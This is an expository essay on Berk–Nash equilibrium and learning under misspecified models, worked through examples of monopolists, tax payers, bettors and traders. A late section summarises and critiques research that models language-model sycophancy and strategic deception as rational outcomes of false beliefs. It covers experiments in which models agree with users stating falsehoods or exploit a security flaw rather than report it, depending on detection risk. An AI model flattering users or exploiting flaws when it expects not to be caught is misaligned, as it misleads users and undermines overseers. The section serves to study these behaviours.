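| 0.01 | 40 − 3.16 × price | 67.4 | 83.9 | 10 |
| 1/36 | 40 − 3.33 × price | 66.7 | 66.7 | Either |
| 1/16 | 40 − 3.5 × price | 66 | 50 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 39 − 3.5 × price | 64 | 40 | 2 |
| 1 | Any permitted line that gives 2 units at price 10 | 53.6 to 60 | 20 | 2 |

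The table also shows that the equilibrium is unique, because the evidence makes the high price look attractive below 1/36 and the low price look attractive above it.

In equilibrium, the monopolist expects to sell 33.3 units at a price of 2 but sells 34, and expects to sell 6.7 units at a price of 10 but sells 2. Although it rarely charges 10, that price accounts for about 58 per cent of the remaining misfit, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. Over all rounds, the monopolist expects to sell an average of 32.6 units but sells 33.1. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* concludes that a theorist who matched the mean instead of minimising the divergence would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

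### Why an equilibrium always exists, and why Nash's proof fails

The monopolist has no equilibrium in pure prices, but *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* proves that every game has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, under two conditions. The sets of states, signals, actions and consequences must be finite, and the model set must meet some regularity conditions.

The standard proof that a Nash equilibrium exists maps each strategy profile to its set of best replies, then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to find a profile that is among its own best replies. The theorem needs each set of best replies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. This holds for Nash equilibrium because a player judges all her replies by the same belief. With Berk–Nash equilibrium, several hypotheses may fit equally well, and one reply may be best under one of them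 while another reply is best under a different one, so convexity can fail.

The agent from Berk's tied case, for example, considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as possible chances of heads, though the coin is fair. In each round it can take a free ticket that pays $1 on heads, a free ticket that pays $1 on tails, or 70 cents in cash. The heads ticket is optimal if the agent is sure the chance is 0.75, and the tails ticket is optimal if it is sure the chance is 0.25. But no single belief makes it optimal to mix the two tickets, because the agent would have to value them equally, at 50 cents each, and would then prefer the cash.

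The existence proof avoids this problem by adding small random shocks to payoffs, which each player sees privately before she acts. Exact ties then have probability zero, so each belief leads to a unique set of choice probabilities, which change smoothly with the belief. The set of best replies may still not be convex, so the proof applies a fixed-point argument to beliefs. For each belief, it finds the resulting choice probabilities σ, then the hypotheses Θ(σ) that best fit the data those choices generate, and then the set of all beliefs confined to Θ(σ). This set is convex because a mixture of two beliefs confined to Θ(σ) is also confined to Θ(σ). By a general version of Kakutani's theorem, some belief belongs to its own set. Finally, the proof shrinks the shocks to zero and shows that the equilibria of the shocked games approach an equilibrium of the original game.

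Without one of the regularity conditions, an equilibrium may not exist. The condition is that if a hypothesis gives probability zero to something that can happen, the model set must contain hypotheses arbitrarily close to it that give it positive probability. Suppose action A succeeds a quarter of the time and action B three quarters of the time. The agent allows for two hypotheses: either A never succeeds and B succeeds three quarters of the time, or both succeed a quarter of the time. Its payoffs make A the best choice under the first hypothesis and B the best choice under the second. If it ever takes A, A's successes rule out the first hypothesis, so B is the best choice. If it takes only B, the first hypothesis fits perfectly, so A is the best choice. No strategy is optimal under the hypothesis that best fits the data it generates, so there is no equilibrium.

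### Two tax models and an instructor

How much a false model costs depends on where its errors fall, as a pair of tax models in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* makes clear. A worker chooses an effort x at a cost c(x) and earns an income z = x + ω, where ω is normal noise with mean zero. She pays a tax τ(z) under a progressive schedule, in which the marginal rate, the tax on the next dollar, rises with income. She knows how effort turns into income but doesn't realise that the marginal rate depends on income. She may hold either of two false models:

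- Model A: tax is a proportion of income, t = (θ + ε)z.
- Model B: tax is a straight line, t = θ₁ + θ₂z + ε.

In both models, ε is standard normal noise. Apart from constants, the divergences are ½E[(τ(z)/z − θ)²] for A and ½E[(τ(z) − θ₁ − θ₂z)²] for B. The paper prints them with a minus sign, but this contradicts its definition of the divergence. Under A, the best-fitting θ is the expected average tax rate, E[τ(z)/z]. Under B, the best fit is the ordinary least-squares line, whose slope is the covariance of tax and income divided by the variance of income. For normal noise, that slope equals the expected marginal rate, E[τ′(z)], by Stein's lemma.

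The worker raises her effort until its marginal cost equals the share of extra income she thinks she will keep, so c′(x) = 1 − θ in A and c′(x) = 1 − θ₂ in B. The true optimum satisfies c′(x) = 1 − E[τ′(z)], and B leads her to the same condition. Under a progressive schedule the average rate is below the marginal rate, so A leads her to work too much.

If the tax on income z is z²/200 and the cost of effort x is x²/200, the average tax rate is z/200 and the marginal rate is z/100. The optimal effort solves 1 − x/100 = x/100, which gives 50, and the worker chooses this under model B. Under model A she solves 1 − x/200 = x/100 and chooses about 66.7. Her income minus tax and the cost of effort is 25 under B and 22.2 under A, ignoring a small constant due to the noise.

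Model B is still badly wrong about the schedule as a whole. At an effort of 50, the worker believes that the state pays her about 12.5 and then takes half of everything she earns. She would expect to pay 37.5 on an income of 100, where the true tax is 50. But B gives the correct marginal tax rate at the effort she chooses, and her decision depends only on that rate.

In another example from the same paper, based on a story from Tversky and Kahneman, an instructor's false model does affect his decision. A student performs twice, and the two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. After the first, the instructor praises or criticises the student. His remark has no effect on the second performance, but he believes that the second equals the first plus the effect of his remark plus noise, which leaves no room for regression to the mean. His reputation suffers if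 he criticises good work or praises bad work, in proportion to how good or bad the work was.

If he criticises everyone below the average and praises everyone above it, students he criticised improve by 0.80 on average and students he praised get worse by 0.80. He attributes both changes to his remarks, so he begins to criticise some above-average work. If the penalty for lying is 1.81 times the size of the lie, he reaches equilibrium when he criticises the 84 per cent of performances that are less than one standard deviation above the mean. By then his behaviour has changed the beliefs that support it. The best-fitting effects are now +0.29 for criticism and −1.53 for praise, because he praises only outstanding work, which is followed by the largest average decline.

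A theorist could instead assume that the instructor thinks criticism helps and praise harms. The instructor would then have a single hypothesis and nothing to learn, which would make him a frozen-belief agent. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* warns against carrying such an assumed belief from one setting to another. The instructor always ignores regression to the mean, but the beliefs this produces vary with the circumstances, as the two pairs of numbers do.

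### Nash, self-confirming, cursed and analogy-based equilibrium

Several older equilibrium concepts are Berk–Nash equilibria with particular model sets. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* sorts them by whether the players' model sets contain the truth and whether their data can distinguish the best-fitting hypotheses. A game is correctly specified given σ if each player has a hypothesis that matches the true distribution for every signal and action. It is weakly identified given σ if each player's best-fitting hypotheses all make the same predictions for the actions she takes, and strongly identified if they do so for every action.

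When a game is correctly specified and strongly identified, its Berk–Nash equilibria are exactly its Nash equilibria. Without strong identification, a Berk–Nash equilibrium of a correctly specified game is still self-confirming but need not be Nash. For example, an agent is offered a 45-cent ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and it sees the flip only if it buys. It considers two possible chances of heads, 0.25 and 0.5, so its model set contains the truth. If its credence in 0.25 is above one fifth, it declines and sees nothing. With no data, both hypotheses fit perfectly, so the agent can keep declining a good bet forever.

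A model set may look false and still count as correctly specified. In an example that Sargent analysed in 1999, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, but the government believes that any inflation lowers unemployment, whether expected or not. When the public's forecast is steady, the two theories imply the same data, because the forecast becomes part of the intercept in the government's equation. In equilibrium, the government therefore chooses the same policy as it would if it knew that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment.

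The remaining concepts do involve false models. In fully cursed equilibrium (Eyster and Rabin, 2005), players ignore what other people's actions reveal about the state of the world. In analogy-based expectation equilibrium (Jehiel and Koessler, 2008), players sort states into classes and expect others to behave the same way in every state within a class. A trade between a buyer and a stranger illustrates both. The seller asks 20, 40 or 60 dollars with equal probability, and the good is worth 45, 70 or 110 dollars to the buyer, respectively. She bids without knowing the ask or the value, and if the ask is no higher than her bid, she gets the good and pays her bid. A higher bid can therefore get her a better good, but she doesn't know this if she thinks that asks and values are independent.

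| Buyer's model and what she sees | Expected profit at 20 | At 40 | At 60 | Her bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 8.3 | 11.7 | 15.0 | 60 |
| Independence; sees every ask and value | 18.3 | 23.3 | 15.0 | 40 |
| Independence; sees the value only if she trades | 8.3 | 3.3 | −15.0 | 20 |
| Independence within the classes {45} and {70, 110}; sees everything | 8.3 | 18.3 | 15.0 | 40 |
| Independence within the classes {45, 70} and {110}; sees everything | 12.5 | 11.7 | 15.0 | 60 |

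The buyer who believes in independence and sees everything is fully cursed. She learns that the average good is worth 75 dollars and uses that average for every bid. She expects a profit of 23.3 dollars a round and gets 11.7. Her data don't depend on her bid, so Berk's original theorem would be enough to find her beliefs.

If she sees values only when she trades, her bid determines which values she sees. At a bid of 20 she buys only goods worth 45, concludes that goods are worth 45, and has no reason to bid more. At 40 she would see an average of 57.5, which is still too low to justify a bid of 40, so she would return to 20. This is a version of the behavioural equilibrium that Esponda described in 2008. She is right about the expected profit from her own bid but wrong about what higher bids would bring.

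Buyers who sort goods into classes know part of the link between asks and values, and how they sort the goods matters more than how many classes they use. A buyer who puts the 110-dollar good in its own class bids 60, which is correct. If she groups it with the 70-dollar good, she bids 40, as the cursed buyer does.

In games with finitely many states where players see the state and everyone's actions after each round, analogy-based equilibria coincide with the Berk–Nash equilibria of players who have the same analogy classes. Fully cursed equilibrium is the case in which each player's classes group together the states her own signal can't tell apart. Eyster and Rabin, and Jehiel and Koessler, built the mistake into their definitions of equilibrium, whereas Berk–Nash equilibrium derives the mistaken beliefs from data and Bayes' rule, given the set of models the player considers. Jehiel and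 Koessler also offered a different rationale, in which players see only coarse summaries of past play and choose the simplest beliefs consistent with them.

### If behaviour settles

The case for using Berk–Nash equilibrium rests on a theorem about learners. Players repeat the same game, and the state, signals and small payoff shocks are drawn each round independently of earlier rounds. Each player has a model set with finitely many parameters, starts with a prior that gives weight to every region of that set, and updates by Bayes' rule on what she has seen. She believes her environment is stationary and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff in the current round. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* proves that if the players' choice probabilities converge to some σ with positive probability, then σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium of the game with shocks.

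The proof extends Berk's argument to data shaped by the player's own choices. Early rounds, in which the player behaved differently, make up a shrinking share of the data. A law of large numbers for dependent observations then shows that the average misfit of each hypothesis approaches K(σ, θ), and the posterior weight away from Θ(σ) vanishes. Beliefs may keep shifting within Θ(σ), but along some subsequence of rounds they converge to a belief μ. The shocks make choice probabilities vary continuously with beliefs, so σ must be optimal under μ.

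The shocks also keep a player's choice probabilities from jumping at the point of indifference. Without them, the monopolist, for example, never randomises and charges whichever price looks better that day. Esponda and Pouzo show that σ still has a meaning without shocks, as the long-run frequency of each action. If the frequencies converge and the game is weakly identified, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The monopolist's problem meets the identification condition because every mixture of prices has a single best-fitting line, so its share of high prices could converge only to 1/36. Without weak identification, the limit may be only a generalised Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which a different best-fitting belief justifies each action. The agent with the coin tickets could mix heads and tails in a generalised equilibrium, but not in an ordinary one.

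The theorem also extends to players who care about future rounds, again under weak identification. An updater with foresight might take an action with a low immediate payoff in order to learn from it. But in a steady state where its best-fitting hypotheses agree about the consequences of its current action, more data from that action cannot change its beliefs, so the action is worth only its immediate payoff. Any alternative is worth its immediate payoff plus the expected value of what the updater would learn, which by its own reckoning is never negative. If the updater still keeps its current action, that action must be best on immediate payoff alone, which is the optimality condition. Foresight can therefore remove steady states but not add any. A patient agent that could buy 45-cent tickets every round would probably buy a few to learn about the coin, and would not get stuck.

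None of this guarantees that behaviour settles, and the monopolist's price never does. There are also equilibria that learners cannot reach. For example, the agent that allows only for 0.25 and 0.75 has a Berk–Nash equilibrium in which it is certain of 0.75 and always takes the heads ticket. But this agent's credence never settles, so it keeps returning to the tails ticket.

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* proves a limited converse, following a method that Fudenberg and Kreps used for Nash equilibrium in 1993. If a game with shocks is weakly identified at an equilibrium σ, then for some prior and some nearly optimal way of playing, play converges to σ with probability one. "Nearly optimal" means that players may make mistakes, as long as the payoff they lose by them shrinks to zero over time. The players start out convinced that the equilibrium strategy is right and depart from it only on strong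 evidence. While they follow it, the data support it more and more strongly, so the payoff loss that must be allowed keeps shrinking. The result depends on a well-chosen prior, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary learners will reach σ.

With several players, the assumption of a stationary environment is false while anyone is still learning and becomes accurate only if play converges. The assumption also rules out players who try to manipulate what others learn. Esponda and Pouzo note that a player who knew her opponents' learning rules could try this, and that the outcome need not then be a Nash equilibrium. Her opponents might anticipate the manipulation, and capturing that would require modeling what each player believes about the others' models, and so on indefinitely.

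The results also cover players who commit to a plan before the round starts, choosing an action for each signal they might receive, and who see the signal and the consequence afterwards. They apply in the same way to games with several moves if the players choose complete plans and understand the order of moves. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* leaves open how to define equilibrium for players who move in turn and revise their beliefs between moves, or who misunderstand the order of play.

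## When misspecified learning does not settle

The monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 has no equilibrium at a single price. Esponda and Pouzo show that a learner's actions can converge only to an equilibrium, so this monopolist's price never stops changing. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) describes Nyarko's original version, in which a monopolist chooses between two prices and considers two demand curves, neither of them true. With a correct model, Nyarko's monopolist would settle on the optimal price.

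### How the cycle runs

Suppose that sales always equal their averages and that the monopolist has charged 10 for its first 100 rounds. Every demand curve that fits those sales implies that a price of 2 would earn more, so it cuts its price to 2. It then sells 34 units a round, and as these rounds accumulate, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which makes a price of 10 look better. By about round 3,600, the first 100 rounds make up only 1/36 of the data, and the monopolist tries 10 again. It expects to sell 6.7 units but sells 2. This single result makes it return to a price of 2 for about 35 rounds, and it continues to charge 10 about once every 36 rounds indefinitely.

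The monopolist sees little reason in its accounts to suspect the model, because in the long run it earns the average of 66.7 a round that it expects. It slightly underestimates its revenue at the low price (66.7 against 68) and greatly overestimates it at the high one (66.7 against 20). These errors cancel over time because the best-fitting slope makes the errors in quantity, weighted by price, sum to zero, and price times quantity is revenue. The monopolist would still earn more, 68 a round on average, by always charging 2.

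### Tracking shares instead of actions

Although the price never converges, the share of rounds at each price does. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto made these shares the object of study, in work published in 2021. After round t + 1, the share of an action is

new share = old share + (1/(t + 1)) × (A − old share),

where A is 1 if the agent took the action in that round and 0 if it did not. An extension of Berk's theorem supplies the link to beliefs. After many rounds, the posterior has nearly all its weight on the hypotheses that best fit the data generated at the current shares, so the shares alone approximately determine which actions the agent may take next.

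The steps shrink as 1/t, and the random part of them averages out. On a clock that advances by 1/t in round t, the shares therefore follow a smooth path, which solves

rate of change of σ = (some mixture of actions that are optimal under beliefs confined to Θ(σ)) − σ.

Here σ is the list of shares and Θ(σ) is the set of hypotheses that best fit the data those shares generate. Mathematicians call this a differential inclusion because an indifferent agent may move in several directions. For the monopolist, the share of high prices rises when it is below 1/36 and falls when it is above. Time is measured on a logarithmic scale, so falling from a share of 1 to a share of 1/36 takes ln 36, or about 3.6, units. The number of rounds must therefore grow 36-fold, as it did from 100 to 3,600.

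If every solution of the inclusion approaches the same set of shares, within a time that doesn't depend on where it starts, then the agent's actual shares converge to that set with probability one. The monopolist's share of high prices therefore converges to 1/36. But the theorem can't rule out convergence to an unstable equilibrium, where any small departure grows, because one solution of the inclusion stays exactly at that equilibrium. Murooka and Yamamoto (2025) gave conditions under which the probability of such convergence is zero.

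### Which actions can last

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack found in 2021 that a learner cannot settle on some actions that are Berk–Nash equilibria. For example, always taking the heads ticket is an equilibrium for an agent that believes a fair coin's chance of heads must be either 0.25 or 0.75, but that agent never settles on it.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved that only a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium can be a limit action. An action is a uniform equilibrium if, for every prediction that ties for the best fit to the action's results, some belief that makes that prediction justifies the action. The heads ticket fails this test because no belief that makes the prediction 0.25 justifies it. Under weak identification only one prediction fits best, so the uniform condition is the same as the ordinary one.

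A stronger condition also guarantees that an action can last. An action is a uniformly strict equilibrium if it is the only optimal choice under every belief confined to its best-fitting hypotheses. These are exactly the uniformly stable actions, meaning that an agent that starts with nearly all its credence close enough to those hypotheses will settle on the action with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even if it is patient and values experiments. In Esponda and Pouzo's sketch of the argument, the action is better than its rivals by a fixed margin near those beliefs, and taking it produces data that tend to keep beliefs there. Unlucky data may push beliefs out, but only finitely often.

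That still leaves open whether an agent with some other prior ever gets close enough. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack showed that, for agents who believe their actions don't affect the outcomes they observe, every uniformly strict equilibrium has a positive chance of being the final outcome under any prior that rules out none of the hypotheses. Suppose a large trader thinks that its orders don't move the price, when in fact the price rises on 70 per cent of the days it buys and 30 per cent of the days it sells. It considers only two possible chances of a rise, 0.6 and 0.25, and buys if it thinks a rise more likely than not. Buying generates evidence for 0.6, and selling generates evidence for 0.25. Depending on early luck, the trader may end up buying permanently or selling permanently.

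### Odds that rise on average and still vanish

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) worked with beliefs instead of actions and recovered a version of the martingale argument. The usual argument fails for a misspecified learner because its credences are martingales only under its own false probabilities. With the fair coin and the hypotheses 0.25 and 0.6, a head multiplies the odds on 0.25 by 0.417 and a tail multiplies them by 1.875. The odds on the worse hypothesis therefore rise by about 15 per cent a flip on average, even though they go to zero with probability one, because they become enormous in rare runs with many tails.

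The fourth root of the odds behaves better. Its multipliers are 0.803 and 1.170, with an average of 0.987. A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average is a nonnegative supermartingale, and such quantities converge. The general rule uses some power q > 0. Hypothesis θ q-dominates θ′ under action a if

the true average of [Q_θ′(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a)]^q ≤ 1,

where y is the consequence. If θ has a strictly smaller KL divergence than θ′ under a, then some small enough q makes the inequality hold strictly.

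Certainty in θ is locally stable if, for some q, θ strictly dominates every rival under all the actions the agent takes when nearly certain of θ. If a single rival dominates θ under all those actions, certainty in θ is unstable. This test depends on behavior at beliefs close to certainty, while the equilibrium condition depends only on behavior at certainty itself, so the two can give different answers.

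Suppose a person's ability is either 0.2 or 0.6, and her chance of success at a task is effort × ability + a base rate. The base rate is 0.30, but she believes it is 0.25, so she credits too few of her successes to luck. She dislikes effort and makes it only to learn her ability, so she tries less as she becomes surer of it. Her true ability is 0.2. At an effort of 0.5 she succeeds 40 per cent of the time, which is closer to the 35 per cent she would expect if her ability were low than to the 55 per cent she would expect if it were high. At an effort of 0.1 she succeeds 32 per cent of the time, which is closer to the 31 per cent she would expect with high ability than to the 27 per cent she would expect with low ability. The ability that better fits her results switches at an effort of about 0.25.

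She therefore cannot stay convinced of the truth. As she approaches certainty that her ability is low, her effort drops below about 0.25 and the data start to favor high ability. Certainty that her ability is high is stable, since the data support it at low effort. Certainty of either ability is a Berk–Nash equilibrium belief, because at zero effort the data don't depend on ability and both hypotheses fit equally well. A smaller error in the base rate lowers the effort threshold but doesn't remove it. Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed that with more than two possible abilities, beliefs converge to the highest one whatever the truth, even if the error is arbitrarily small.

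### When each price refutes its own model

All these results concern agents that choose the best action given their whole belief. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied Thompson sampling, a common learning algorithm. In each round, it draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its current credences, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. It therefore experiments without calculating the value of an experiment.

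When a learner has two hypotheses with different optimal actions, the long-run behaviour of beliefs depends on which hypothesis better fits the data from each action. If each action's data better fit the hypothesis under which that action is optimal, the learner locks into one of the two, as the trader did. If one hypothesis fits better under both actions, beliefs converge to it. If each action's data better fit the other hypothesis, beliefs never converge.

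One of the paper's applications is a monopolist that is wrong about the slope of demand. Suppose true demand is 15 − 2 × price, and the monopolist believes that it is either 12 − price (high demand) or 8 − price (low demand). The best price is 6 if demand is high and 4 if it is low. At a price of 6, the monopolist sells 3 units on average, which is closer to the low-demand prediction of 2 than to the high-demand prediction of 6. At a price of 4, it sells 7 on average, which is closer to the high-demand prediction of 8 than to the low-demand prediction of 4. If sales vary around their average with variance 1, each round moves the log odds by 4 nats on average, towards low demand when the price is 6 and towards high demand when it is 4.

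A shift of 4 nats multiplies the odds by about 55, so the monopolist is often nearly sure of one hypothesis and nearly sure of the other a few rounds later. The agent with the tied coin hypotheses also swings forever, but its swings grow longer with time because its odds are not pulled back towards the middle, as the monopolist's always are. Dai and colleagues proved that the probability distribution of the monopolist's beliefs converges to a fixed one spread over the whole range between 0 and 1, so more data will not narrow it.

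The beliefs in this outcome fall outside the Berk–Nash framework, but the prices do so less clearly. In the long run, the upward and downward movements in the log odds must cancel, so the monopolist charges each price half the time. With this split, both hypotheses fit equally well and each price is optimal under one of them, so the split is a generalised Berk–Nash equilibrium. The monopolist earns 18 a round at the high price and 28 at the low one. Its average of 23 is 5 less than it would earn by always charging 4, and it loses this amount every round for as long as it trades.

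Endless mixing among all the hypotheses becomes harder to sustain as their number grows. It requires a set of credences at which the average pulls cancel in every direction, and the pulls must also bring beliefs back to that point when they move away. Dai and colleagues expect that in large model sets the data will usually eliminate hypotheses until one or a few remain.

### What survives elimination

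Esponda and Pouzo (2025) also define Berk–Nash rationalizability, which applies whether or not the learning process converges. For a set of actions A, let Γ(A) contain every action that is optimal under some belief confined to the hypotheses that best fit the data from some mixture of actions in A. A set A is self-justifying if it is contained in Γ(A), and the rationalizable actions form the largest self-justifying set. One finds this set by applying Γ to the set of all available actions, then to the result, and so on, each time removing the actions that no such belief justifies. With probability one, every action that the learner takes infinitely often, or comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often, is rationalizable.

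A special case of a model by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) illustrates the elimination. An overconfident worker's average output is (ability + effort) × θ, where θ is the return to effort. Her ability and θ are both 1, but she is sure that her ability is 2 and tries to learn θ. Effort a costs a²/2, so she chooses a equal to her estimate of θ. If she always makes effort a, she produces 1 + a on average and concludes that θ is (1 + a)/(2 + a). If she varies her effort, her estimate lies between the estimates she would reach by always making her lowest effort and by always making her highest.

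| Round of elimination | Efforts that survive |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 0.636 |
| 3 | 0.615 to 0.621 |
| Limit | 0.618 |

Because only one effort remains after elimination, hers converges with probability one to 0.618, which solves a = (1 + a)/(2 + a). The first round eliminates the best effort, 1, because a worker who made that effort would produce 2 where she expected 3, and would lower her estimate of θ.

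For the monopolist with prices 2 and 10, data from charging only 2 make 10 look better, and data from charging only 10 make 2 look better. The pair therefore justifies itself, and elimination removes neither price. Self-correction only stops the monopolist from charging one price forever. It never settles, and it keeps returning to a price that earns 20 instead of 68. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack showed in 2017 that a forward-looking agent may fail to settle where a short-sighted one would, because it keeps seeing a benefit in experimenting.

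### Language models as misspecified learners

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply rationalizability to AI. They claim that sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), hallucination and strategic deception are optimal behaviour for an agent with a misspecified model of its surroundings, rather than errors that more training would remove.

In their account of sycophancy, an agent can agree with a mistaken user or correct him, and it receives a reward with some probability that depends on what it does. The agent believes that if agreeing earns a reward with probability θ, correcting earns one with probability 1 − θ. It cannot represent an environment that usually rewards both, or neither. If it agrees in a share π of rounds, and the true reward probabilities are p_S for agreeing and p_H for correcting, its best-fitting hypothesis is

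θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H),

and it agrees if θ exceeds one half.

| True chance of reward: agreeing, correcting | θ after only agreeing | θ after only correcting | What the learner does | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Agrees | Agree |
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Corrects | Correct |
| 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Locks into either | Correct |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Never settles | Correct |

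Rewarding honesty more often than sycophancy is therefore not enough to make honesty the only action that survives elimination. That happens only if correcting earns a reward more than half the time and agreeing earns one less than half the time. Xu and colleagues call the last row a 2-cycle, because the belief that each action produces favors the other action. A Bayesian learner would not alternate from round to round, though. By the method of shares, it would end up agreeing in a third of rounds, the share at which θ is exactly one half.

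Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy experiment, a user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model either agreed or corrected the user and received a score of 0 or 1. They tried 100 combinations of the two reward probabilities and ran each one 10 times for 50 rounds. The model's only record of its experience was the 10 most recent rounds, which were included in the prompt. They report more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions across their two experiments.

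The results broadly follow the table. When only correcting usually earned a reward, the median rate of sycophancy over the last ten rounds was near zero in all six models, and when only agreeing did, it was near 100%. When both usually earned a reward, results varied widely between repetitions, and when neither did, the models switched most often from round to round. Xu and colleagues conclude that this rules out an agent with a correct model, but their benchmark agent already knows the reward probabilities. An agent with a correct model that still has to learn them can also get stuck on agreeing if it never finds out how often correcting is rewarded, just as an agent can keep declining a good ticket. A simple rule of repeating whatever was just rewarded and changing after a failure would also produce frequent switching when rewards are rare.

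In the deception experiment, agents chose between reporting a security flaw, for a certain 10 points, and exploiting it, for 100 points if undetected and −100 if caught. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the risk of being caught is below 0.45. An agent whose model allows no risk above 0.1 will therefore always exploit. If the true risk is 0.6, exploiting loses 20 points a round on average, but the agent's estimate rises only to 0.1, where it still expects exploiting to earn 80. Xu and colleagues call this a "locked-in" equilibrium. The agent updates correctly but ends up behaving exactly like one whose beliefs never change.

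The experiment tested the models under three system prompts, at 11 levels of true risk. Models with the overconfident prompt exploited nearly 100 per cent of the time even as the risk approached 1, and those with the pessimistic prompt almost never did, even at zero risk. But the overconfident prompt told the model that the risk was below 10 per cent and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". That describes an agent with frozen beliefs, and a model could produce the same result by obeying the prompt without learning. The experiment shows that the models follow such instructions, but it cannot show that a model free to update its beliefs failed to do so in response to the evidence.

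The third prompt instructed the model to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 0.1 and 0.6. These models exploited less as the risk rose, but often still exploited when it was above 0.45. Xu and colleagues interpret this as support for their theory, because exploiting is rationalizable for such an agent. But rationalizability only limits what a learner can do in the long run. A Bayesian with these beliefs would exploit only finitely many times, because exploiting infinitely often would teach it that the risk was too high. A model given only its last ten rounds loses the record of its failures after ten rounds of reporting, which could explain why it tries exploiting again.

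Prompting can therefore test whether a language model's choices resemble those of a misspecified learner, but these experiments don't establish that misspecified learning causes the resemblance. Xu and colleagues cite research that treats learning from examples in a prompt as implicit Bayesian inference, but the theorems assume that evidence accumulates without limit, which a ten-round window prevents. A sharper test would collect the model's forecasts as well as its choices. After many rounds in which agreeing is rewarded 60 per cent of the time, a model with the proposed misspecification should forecast that correcting would be rewarded 40 per cent of the time, even if it has never tried correcting.

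The proposed remedy is to design agents whose model sets exclude the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. In the security game, the agent's model set would exclude a low risk of being caught. By the paper's theorem, such an agent reports the flaw whatever the true risk is. For the same reason, no evidence could teach it that the risk was low.

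## Whether a better fit makes better decisions

Evidence improves the fit of an updater's beliefs even when its model set is false, but whether it also improves the updater's decisions depends on the choices it faces. After many flips of a fair coin, an updater with the model set {0.25, 0.6} is practically certain that the chance of heads is 0.6. Suppose a seller then offers, before each flip, a ticket that costs 55 cents and pays $1 on heads. The updater expects to gain 5 cents per ticket, so it buys every one and loses 5 cents a flip on average. A frozen-belief agent that is certain of 0.25 never buys and loses nothing, although the KL divergence of its belief from the truth is about seven times as large.

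If the ticket costs 45 cents, the ranking reverses. The updater still buys and now gains 5 cents a flip, while the frozen-belief agent never buys and gains nothing.

With tickets like these, a false belief does harm only when the price is between the believed chance and the true one. The updater makes the wrong choice at prices between 50 and 60 cents, and the frozen-belief agent at prices between 25 and 50 cents. If every price from 0 to $1 is equally likely, the updater earns 0.5 cents a flip less than an agent that knows the coin is fair, and the frozen-belief agent earns 3.1 cents less. An agent that doesn't know which prices it will face therefore has some reason to prefer the better fit.

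A hypothesis that fits better, as measured by KL divergence, does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose a buyer is offered a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, at a price drawn uniformly between $0 and $1. Compared with knowing the true chance of heads, the buyer's average loss is half the squared distance between the believed chance and the true one, and KL divergence can rank hypotheses differently. If the true chance is 0.75, the hypothesis 0.5 fits better than 0.95, but a buyer who believes 0.5 loses an average of 3.1 cents a flip, while one who believes 0.95 loses 2 cents.

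Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, describe a bet in which a better-fitting belief always gives a higher expected payoff. An agent divides one unit of money between heads and tails, receives the amount it put on the side that comes up, and values that amount by its logarithm. Its best split puts a share on heads equal to its believed chance of heads. If the coin is fair, an agent that believes this chance is 0.6 gets an average of 0.0204 less utility per flip than a fully informed agent, and one that believes it is 0.25 gets 0.1438 less. Each loss equals the KL divergence of the agent's belief from the true distribution, so Bayes' rule moves the agent towards the hypothesis that pays best.

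In another of their examples, the updater would do better without any evidence. A coin lands heads with chance 0.7, the agent considers only 0.45 and 0.9, and it earns a dollar for each correct guess. The updater settles on 0.45 because its divergence from the truth is smaller, at 0.127 against 0.154 for 0.9. It then guesses tails and earns an average of 30 cents a flip. An agent that always believes 0.9 guesses heads and averages 70 cents, as much as one that knows the true chance. Because the two hypotheses fit almost equally well, luck can keep the updater guessing heads for a long time. After 2,000 flips, about one in seven updaters that started at even odds still favours 0.9.

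The updater can't foresee such losses because, under its own prior, free evidence never lowers its expected payoff. With credence one half in each of 0.25 and 0.6, it expects that learning about the coin will let it buy 55-cent tickets if the chance is 0.6, gaining 5 cents a flip, and avoid them if the chance is 0.25. Its expected gain is therefore 2.5 cents a flip. But this average covers only the coins in its model set, and the actual coin is not one of them.

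### Four sellers with the same false model set

The monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 earns 66.7 a round if it updates, compared with 68 if it always charges 2 and 20 if it always charges 10. The table compares this seller with three that never update. All four use the same demand lines, with intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5.

| Seller | Belief about demand | Price | Sales expected at that price | Actual sales | Revenue a round |
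|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen on one line | 40 − 3 × price | 10 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Frozen on one line | 33 − 3.5 × price | 2 | 26 | 34 | 68 |
| Frozen, with every line equally likely | 36.5 − 3.25 × price on average | 2 | 30 | 34 | 68 |
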